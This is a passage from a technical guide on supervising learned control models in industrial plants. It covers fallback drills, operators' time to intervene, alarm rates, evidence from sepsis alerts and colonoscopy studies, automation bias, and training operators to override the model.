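| Shadow mode | 28 days, at least 99% of outputs on time, none outside the command limits |
| Advisory mode | Four weeks, at least 80% of recommendations accepted, no open safety objection |
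| Live trial | 12 weeks in pairs of days, order decided by lot, first two hours after each handover excluded |
| Energy | At least 5% less than the old rules, with a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero |
| Service | Average water temperature no more than 0.3 °C further above its setpoint than under the old rules, and no increase in complaints |
| Wear | No more chiller starts per week than under the old rules |
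| Automatic fallbacks | No more than one a week, each with a known cause |
| Approved conditions | Only weather and load bands in which each controller has run for at least 40 hours |
| Fallback drill | Passed within 30 days before the live trial, and again before full use |
| Person who can stop the trial | Ana Ruiz, facility manager; at night, Tom Weber, shift engineer |

The fallback drill has five steps:

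1. On a day with a moderate cooling load, a technician stands by at the chillers while another disconnects the model from the network.
2. The old rules must take over within 11 minutes, the time limit set in the local controller.
3. For the next hour, the water must stay within 1 °C of its setpoint, and no chiller may start or stop more than once.
4. After the technician restores the connection, the model must stay off until an operator turns it back on.
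5. During a later night shift, Ruiz phones the operator on duty without warning and asks for the model to be switched off. The operator must do it within two minutes and without help.

Ruiz and Weber can stop the trial at any time without asking the vendor or the manager responsible for energy savings, both of whom have an interest in continuing it. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the model. The answer should be on the sheet in advance, and any operator who sees immediate danger should be free to switch the model off before calling anyone.

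If the model misses a threshold, engineers return it to the stage where they can best study the fault. A lost command calls for more hardware tests, while a poor response to a changed setpoint calls for new training data and another round of unit tests. After approval, the campus can still run the old rules one day in every 14. If the model saves 10%, this reduces the saving by about 0.7 percentage points, but it lets the owner keep measuring the saving and regularly confirm that the old rules still work.

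## Giving operators the time and information to intervene

In the last step of the fallback drill, the manager phones to tell the operator that the model must be switched off. In ordinary operation there is no such call, so the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out whether the model, a sensor or a machine is the cause, and act before any harm is done.

### The time budget

Two quantities decide whether an operator can intervene in time:

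time available = distance to the limit / rate of change

time needed = noticing + diagnosing + acting + response of the process

The time needed has to be shorter, with some margin, because people are slower on a bad night than in a drill.

Suppose a factory stores 50,000 litres of hot water, which must stay above 60 °C. The model wrongly leaves the boiler off while the factory draws 200 kW of heat. That much water gives up about 58 kWh for each degree it cools, so the temperature falls by roughly 3.4 °C an hour. An alarm at 64 °C gives operators 4 × 58 / 200 = 1.16 hours, or about 70 minutes, before the water reaches 60 °C.

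An operator might take 10 minutes to notice the alarm, 20 to find out that the boiler is off and why, and 5 to hand control to the old rules. The boiler then needs 15 minutes to deliver heat. The total is 50 minutes, which leaves 20 to spare. But at night, when one person looks after two sites, noticing the alarm might take 40 minutes. The total would then be 80 minutes, and the water would get too cold. Raising the alarm threshold to 66 °C would give the operator about 105 minutes, but it would also cause more alarms on mornings when the tank temperature dips briefly and recovers by itself.

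Grid voltage can change too quickly for an operator to intervene. Suppose a line fails, and the voltage at a substation drops from 97% of its normal value towards a limit of 90%, losing one percentage point a second. The operator has 7 seconds to act. Noticing the drop might take 5 seconds, diagnosing it 20 and sending a command another 5, or 30 in all. An excellent screen might cut that to 15 seconds, which is still too slow, so automatic voltage regulators and protective relays have to deal with the emergency.

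The owner of a fast process should ask people to review plans and limits in advance, and not count on them to catch individual commands. For example, if the model produces the switching plan at four in the afternoon for the evening peak, an engineer has an hour or more to check what would happen if a line failed.

Earlier detection also gives operators more time. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues tested diagnostic software with licensed crews in a simulated nuclear control room (*Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, 2017). In one scenario, a pipe carrying reactor coolant developed a small leak. The software identified a fault within 18 seconds, while the plant's own alarms would have taken 26 minutes. In another, a pump seal leaked too little to set off any alarm, but the operators found the leak within two minutes with the software's help.

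The software compared readings with physical equations and was not a learned model, but a learned anomaly detector could save time in the same way. In the first scenario, the software could not distinguish a break from a blockage or pinpoint the location, so the crew would have had to spend some of the extra 26 minutes finding out.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

A sensitive detector gives earlier warnings but usually more false ones. Suppose a model makes 10,000 checks a day, and one of them coincides with a real fault. The model detects 95% of real faults (its sensitivity) and correctly stays silent in 99% of healthy cases (its specificity). On an average day:

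- real alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99

About 101 alarms sound, and only one is real. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99% of the time, so operators learn to ignore them.

Two publications set the usual benchmarks for alarm rates: ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets for large plants with a central control room:

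| Measure, per operator | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. These figures come from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191. The fourth edition of EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, came out in 2024, so an owner should check the targets there before writing them into a contract.

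Spread evenly over the day, 101 alarms come to 0.7 every ten minutes. That is within the target, but the target covers all of an operator's alarms, including those the plant already produces. According to *Facts at your Fingertips* in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, many chemical plants produce thousands of alarms a day. False alarms also tend to cluster, because the same unusual conditions cause repeated errors in the model. If 30 of the 101 arrived during one hot hour, the operator would get five every ten minutes.

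The average target is based on an operator needing about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. At that pace, handling 101 alarms a day to find one fault would take almost 17 hours. An owner who looks only at the alarm rate could approve this model, so the acceptance test should also cover the share of alarms that are real.

Raising the specificity to 99.9% would cut false alarms to ten a day. Alternatively, the system could wait for a second positive check before raising an alarm. If the fault persists and errors in successive checks are independent, this cuts false alarms to about one a day and still catches 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, of real faults. But the errors are rarely independent. A stuck sensor, for example, will cause the same error in both checks. Waiting also uses some of the time available to intervene, though this matters little for a tank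 of hot water.

Engineers can test new alarm settings on old data. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests replaying the past month or year of alarms as if the settings had already been in place. It also recommends starting with "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily, and asking operators which alarms help them. If most of a detector's alarms come from one badly placed sensor, a small repair may be enough.

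### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience with false alarms from learned models than most factories do. Many use software to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), which studies the most common of these programs, cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A correct early alert is therefore valuable, but every false one takes a nurse or doctor away from another patient.

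The American health-records company Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

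NHLBI, the US institute for heart, lung and blood research, reports that Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, or 67%, although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Staff who responded to every high score would have had to examine 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

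Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false positives, and pointed to a smaller study in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths. The dispute was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis is correct on its own terms, but objects that it used billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient had sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) later supported the critics. It tested the same version at two emergency departments in one county and found that random alerts would have had a similar specificity.

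#### The TREWS studies

Two 2022 studies reported more hopeful results for a different system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. TREWS prompted a doctor or other qualified clinician to open each alert and confirm or dismiss it. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the others.

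The study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed the clearest cases first, or responded more slowly on badly staffed wards where patients fared worse for other reasons. The adjustment cannot remove every such difference. The high response rate is firmer evidence, and shows that busy staff will look at alerts if enough of them are useful.

#### What followed

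Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. The second version beat the first at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original.

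The alert load remained high. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, or four to eight if sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. Both ranges treat every score as a separate prediction, and a patient who stays for three days receives 288 scores. Counting this way measures whether a particular alert deserved attention at that moment. Researchers can also count each stay only once, which measures whether the model ever flagged the right patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an AUC of 0.86 by stay but 0.62 by score, with about 24 false alerts for each true one when counting by score.

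Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so counting by score describes their work better. Counting by stay is suitable for deciding whom to put on a watch list. A vendor should report results counted both ways.

A hospital can also suppress repeat alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave them just as inaccurate. They also found that the score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copies another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts. When the model correctly identified a case, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed suspicion, for example by ordering antibiotics. That would be enough time to act, but the researchers did not measure whether patients did better.

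A mediocre model can still help if the alert reaches someone who can act on it. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomised patients in an emergency department that used the first version of Epic's sepsis model. For half of them, a flag appeared in the patient's record and a pharmacist was notified. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. An industrial owner could send a pump alarm to the maintenance planner, leaving the control-room operator free for alarms that need action within minutes.

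### The Torino control-room experiment

An alarm alerts an operator to a problem, while decision support also proposes what to do about it. These proposals save time but may leave the operator with a poorer understanding of the plant. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 48 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, who ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. All had written procedures on the screen, and 25 also had an AI assistant.

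The assistant combined a probabilistic model of the plant, built from physical equations, with a reinforcement learning model. The probabilistic model looked for faults, predicted the plant's behaviour over the next ten minutes and recommended a range for each setting. The reinforcement learning model then picked a precise value. For example, when the automatic nitrogen control failed, the first model recommended switching to manual and setting a flow of 4 to 7 m³ an hour, and the second chose 5.6. If the second model's value fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range.

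| Fault | First action, without / with AI (seconds) | Correct setting, without / with AI (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control fails | 276 / 107 | 339 / 259 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | 267 / 63 | 361 / 155 |
| Temperature control fails | 190 / 117 | 788 / 680 |

The assistant shortened the time to people's first action more reliably than the time to reach the correct setting. The first action came clearly sooner in both nitrogen scenarios, but the difference in time to reach the correct setting was statistically significant only in the second scenario. In the third scenario, the most complicated, neither difference was statistically significant.

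Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the assistant also reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. Participants with the assistant reported less frustration and had a somewhat lower heart rate. Their overall scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire covering factors such as mental demand, effort and time pressure, did not differ significantly from the other group's.

To measure awareness of the situation, the researchers asked participants during each scenario about the state of the plant and what would happen next. The group with the assistant scored lower, but the two groups gave similar ratings when asked afterwards to rate their own awareness. An owner who only asks operators whether they feel well informed could therefore miss the problem.

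*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) uses eye-tracking data to analyse what appears to be the same experiment. Participants with the assistant looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures, and opened fewer detailed views of the plant. The final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. According to the abstract, the assistant increased awareness, but the results section reports lower scores, in line with the earlier paper.

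Lower awareness does little harm while the advice is good, and the researchers treated the assistant's values in these scenarios as close to ideal. In the second scenario, the assistant first wrongly diagnosed a failed control valve, then corrected itself about ten seconds later. The experiment cannot show how students, let alone experienced operators, would respond if the advice stayed wrong. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using the assistant when time is short and otherwise encouraging operators to work through the ordinary procedure. The operator of the heat store has 70 minutes, which should usually be enough time to work through that procedure.

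### What to put on the screen

A supervisor of a learned model needs a few facts that an ordinary control screen does not show. For the chilled-water plant, a display could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| In control now | Model, since 14:05. Old rules ready |
| Chilled-water setpoint | Now 8.0 °C. Model proposes 8.5 °C, old rules 7.5 °C |
| Expected result | Water at 8.3 to 8.9 °C in 15 minutes. Limit 10 °C |
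| Data problems | Flow reading for pump 2 is 20 minutes old |
| Time to limit if cooling stops | 35 minutes |
| Override | One button: "Return to old rules" |

Showing operators whether the model or the old rules are in control prevents a common mistake. If an automatic fallback happened during a shift change, the new operator may believe the model is still running and blame it for what the old rules are doing. The display should take this information from the local controller, which can identify the source of the commands it is carrying out, and not from the model's software, which may have lost its connection.

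The old controller's proposal gives the operator a familiar value to compare with the model's. The model can save energy only if its proposals sometimes differ from the old controller's, so a difference alone does not mean that the model is wrong. Showing the usual size of the difference therefore helps too. If the two proposals are normally within 1 °C of each other, a gap of 3 °C is worth checking even when both values are within the limits.

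Operators can use confidence more easily when it is shown as a range for a measurable result than as a percentage. An operator can check after 15 minutes whether the water was between 8.3 and 8.9 °C, but can do little with "87% confident". Engineers should also check that about nine in ten results fall inside the ranges the display labels as 90%. As with BCOOLER's networks, a faulty sensor can still produce a narrow range around the wrong value, so the display also lists data problems.

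The licensed operators in the study by Ulrich and colleagues wanted a permanent area for fault warnings instead of a pop-up window, because they could also see there when the software had found no fault. They strongly preferred trend graphs to numbers, since nobody can remember the recent history of thousands of readings. They also asked for a scrollable list of past faults. CISA and its partners similarly recommend building the monitoring of an AI system into the operators' existing screens.

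The operators also worried that the software could draw their attention to the wrong place. Ulrich and colleagues use the term cognitive tunnelling for when a person fixes on a small part of the information and overlooks the rest. They marked the suspect component on an overview of the whole turbine system, so that the operator could see related readings beside it, and made warnings easy to dismiss. In the leak scenario, operators pointed out that the software highlighted components, although the most useful clue was the reduced flow. Highlighting the evidence for a fault lets the operator judge whether the diagnosis makes sense.

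In some scenarios the software also replaced a reading it classified as wrong with its own estimate, and displayed a message about the change. This is risky if the estimate is wrong, so the original reading should stay visible next to the estimate.

An override should take one step and lead to a known state. A button labelled "Return to old rules" is better than one labelled "Stop model", which leaves an operator under pressure unsure what will run the plant. The software should request the reason after the override, because some people will delay pressing the button if they have to explain first. A cover over a physical button, or a short press-and-hold on a screen, is enough to prevent accidental presses. At a site like Yokkaichi, where a person takes over the valves, the screen should display a notice of this before the handover and show the current valve positions.

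### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, though less strongly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with category suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

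Having the software explain its output may not stop operators from following its mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians diagnosing patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The highlighted areas sometimes had nothing to do with the disease, but most clinicians missed this warning.

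An AI's explanations can make its wrong advice more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

A plausible reason, given by Fok and Weld (2023) in *In Search of Verifiability*, is that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check the answer, and most explanations merely describe how the model reached it. "Pump 2: high anomaly score, mainly due to motor current" only describes how the model reached its answer. If the message is instead "Pump 2 draws 15% more current than last week at the same flow", the operator can check it on a trend graph. The message should also be short, because reading it uses some of the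 time available to intervene.

None of these experiments involved a control room. CISA and its partners encourage owners to try existing techniques for explaining AI, but call it an open question whether those techniques are adequate for industrial plants. Given the medical results, an owner should not accept an explanation feature as a safeguard until operators have used it on wrong recommendations and caught more of them than they did without it.

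### Asking people to decide first

Another approach is to ask for the person's own judgement before showing the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs, called cognitive forcing, in an experiment with 199 people who swapped ingredients to make meals healthier. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who received a suggestion with an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. They least liked the designs that worked best. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

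Deciding first can also make people less willing to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Asking operators to decide first therefore makes most sense where following a wrong recommendation does more harm than rejecting a good one.

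Having operators record their own choice before they see the model's recommendation takes time, so, like advisory mode in general, it suits infrequent decisions such as planned chiller maintenance. The planner would write down a choice and a reason, open the model's recommendation, and call a colleague if the two differed. In an emergency with only ten minutes to act, the screen should show everything at once, including the recommendation.

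### The dispute over human oversight

Green (2022) makes the broadest case against relying on people to catch errors, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Oversight rules can then make matters worse by giving officials a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm and letting its developers shift the blame to the person overseeing it. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

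Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as operators do when given a recommendation. Combinations tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was more accurate, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Adding explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference on average.

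These results seriously weaken the claim that a person in the loop makes a system safe. There are three reasons they do not settle the question for a control room, though the first two depend on how the owner arranges the work.

Operators can have information that the model lacks, such as the sound of a rattling pump. In many experiments, however, the person and the AI receive the same image or text, so a less accurate person has little to add. CISA and its partners advise owners to have staff check AI outputs against other sources, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors and their own senses. A remote operator who sees only the model's output loses most of this advantage.

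Average accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. An operator catches half of the wrong ones but also rejects 2% of the good ones, or 198. The operator therefore raises the total number of errors from 100 to 248. But if accepting a wrong recommendation costs €1,000 on average, and rejecting a good one costs €20 because the old rules take over for an hour, the operator reduces the cost of errors from €100,000 to about €54,000. A good fallback makes imperfect oversight more worthwhile because it keeps needless overrides cheap.

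The third reply is to divide the work differently, and a large Swedish trial supports it. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report on more than 105,000 women. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that most went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. This group had 29% more cancers detected, with 44% less reading work and a similar rate of false positives. The trial compared this arrangement with radiologists working without AI, so it does not contradict the meta-analysis or show whether the software alone would have done better still. But it shows that people and a model can work well together in routine use when the software directs people's attention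 to the cases that need it most.

Green's demand for evidence is also reasonable for industrial plants, and an owner can meet it at modest cost. Engineers could mix 20 wrong recommendations with several hundred good ones in a simulator running at the pace of a normal shift, without telling operators which day the wrong ones will appear. If operators catch 12 of the 20, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If the plant's safety case assumes that operators catch nine in ten errors, the owner would have to change that assumption, give the model less authority or add an automatic check.

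## Training operators to understand, question and override the model

An owner whose operators catch only 12 of 20 planted errors can try to raise that number through training. Operators need to know how the model behaves in their own plant and how to run the plant when the model is off, so a general course on artificial intelligence is unlikely to be enough.

### What an operator has to be able to do

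In the chilled-water plant, an operator who supervises a model should be able to:

- **State what the model sees and does not see.** BCOOLER's operators, for example, would need to know which 50 signals it read and what those left out.
- **Recognise unfamiliar conditions.** These are situations that the training data did not cover, such as a record heat wave or the first week after a new tenant moves in.
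- **Check the model against an independent reading.** A thermometer on the pipe is useful here if the model does not use it.
- **Take over.** The operator should know which control to press and what will run the plant afterwards.
- **Run the process without the model.** This means supervising the old rules for a whole shift, or working the valves by hand where no old rules exist.
- **Hand control back.** The operator should first know why the takeover happened, and see fresh readings and a steady water temperature.

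Operators should learn which combinations of conditions are normal, because a combination can be unfamiliar to the model even when each value is within the range of the training data. Suppose the training data covers outdoor temperatures from 5 to 33 °C and cooling loads from 300 to 3,000 kW. A day at 36 °C is easy to recognise as outside the range. A load of 2,800 kW at 6 °C is harder to spot because both values are within range, but the training data may not contain a single such hour, since the buildings normally need that much cooling only in summer.

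For an independent check, a short calculation is often enough:

heat removed (kW) = 4.19 × water flow (litres per second) × temperature difference (°C)

If 50 litres of water per second leave the plant at 8 °C and return at 13 °C, the plant is removing about 1,050 kW of heat. If the model's screen shows a load of 600 kW, at least one reading is wrong, and the operator has a good reason to return to the old rules until the error is found.

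### Why a reliable model makes takeovers harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. It covers conventional automation in process plants and aircraft, but its argument does not depend on how the automation works. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails. An experienced manual operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may control it like a beginner.

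Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they need more skill than usual. An operator who is out of practice may be unable to tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Manual operators also keep an up-to-date mental picture of what the process is doing, and Bainbridge notes that some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. An operator who is doing other work when an alarm sounds starts without that picture. In the earlier hot-water example, building it could take all 20 minutes allowed for diagnosis.

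Watching the screen more closely is not a realistic remedy. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators log the readings does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training. An owner who expects a reliable model to reduce the training budget is therefore probably mistaken. CISA and its partner agencies also list the loss of manual operating skills among the risks of depending on AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When their employer took it away, they had forgotten how to do several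 routine tasks.

How much operators need manual skills depends on what takes over from the model. Operators of the chilled-water plant need them only if the old rules fail too, while those at Yokkaichi need them whenever they stop the model.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. If each of five crews at a plant like Yokkaichi ran the column by hand for two hours a month, the model would be off for 10 of about 720 hours, and the owner would lose only about 1.4% of the model's savings. Each crew would make about eight valve adjustments a month.

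### Evidence from colonoscopy

The most direct evidence on whether people lose skill while using a learned model comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. They examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

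Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate of the 19 doctors, all experienced, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

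#### Objections to reading this as lost skill

The doctors' workload rose sharply at the same time. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that examinations, including those with AI, increased from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

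Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The later patients may therefore have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops, which could partly be because their rates returned to normal after an unusually good period.

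Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. If they worked faster to get through more patients, the detection rate could have fallen without any loss of skill.

The results with AI are also hard to explain by lost skill alone. On days when the software was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% recorded before the software was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. If doctors had only become worse at working unaided, the software should have made up for some or all of the loss. The patients or working conditions may have changed, or doctors may have become less attentive even with the software on. The study cannot separate these explanations.

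van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, interpret the result as "skill reallocation". Doctors practise less what the software does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital does not preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

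#### Later and longer studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. It counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
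| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's results after using AI differed significantly from its results before. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also measured different things. In Poland, doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary.

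A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in how well doctors detected adenomas without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved further. But the study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the software. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have hidden a loss of skill caused by the AI.

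These studies do not establish whether using a model for a few months harms experienced people's skills. An owner cannot measure a loss of skill without a baseline. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the European specialist society's position, recommends monitoring performance before, during and after AI is introduced. In a chilled-water plant, each operator could diagnose ten simulated faults without the model before it goes live, then a comparable set every six months.

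### Practising with a model that fails

Letting operators see a model go wrong has more effect than warning them that it can. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something failed, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and graphs.

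The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail. During training, it worked perfectly for half of them and missed two of the ten faults for the others. In the test that followed, the aid handled 11 faults correctly, missed two, and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Result in the test | Students who had only been warned | Students who had met missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was active | 14.4 | 19.1 |
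| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

Training that included faults the aid missed greatly reduced omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid gives no warning. The advantage had almost gone by the second missed fault, probably because the other group had learned from the first, but in a real plant that first missed fault could cause an accident.

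The training did not reduce commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. About 74% of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who rejected it had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, against 49% among those who accepted it. However, one in five of those who followed the wrong advice had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

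An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, used wrong diagnoses in training instead. Trainees who had seen these checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check the system more often when the aid reported no fault. People apparently learn to distrust only the function they have seen fail, so a course should include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses.

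The groups in these experiments were small, and the participants were not professional operators. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the experiments, in which training reduced some errors and left many others. An owner can reasonably expect a good course to reduce errors, but should not remove an automatic check just because operators have passed the course.

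Showing trainees the model's failures can also make them too suspicious of it. Mori and colleagues describe algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a system's correct advice after seeing it make a mistake. Trainees who see the model fail ten times in a morning should know how rarely it fails in the plant. The test should also include good recommendations and measure how many the operator rejects.

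Mori and colleagues report that no study, in endoscopy or any other field, has addressed training people to interact with AI. The spacecraft experiments come close, but the aid's failures were scripted. Owners therefore have little direct evidence about which training course works best for a learned model, and should measure the results of the courses they run.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show the danger of adding automation to a familiar system without preparing people to override it. The software involved, MCAS, followed written rules and was not a learned model. Boeing added it because the aircraft's larger, further-forward engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If a fuselage sensor indicated too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It could do this again after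 the pilots had corrected it.

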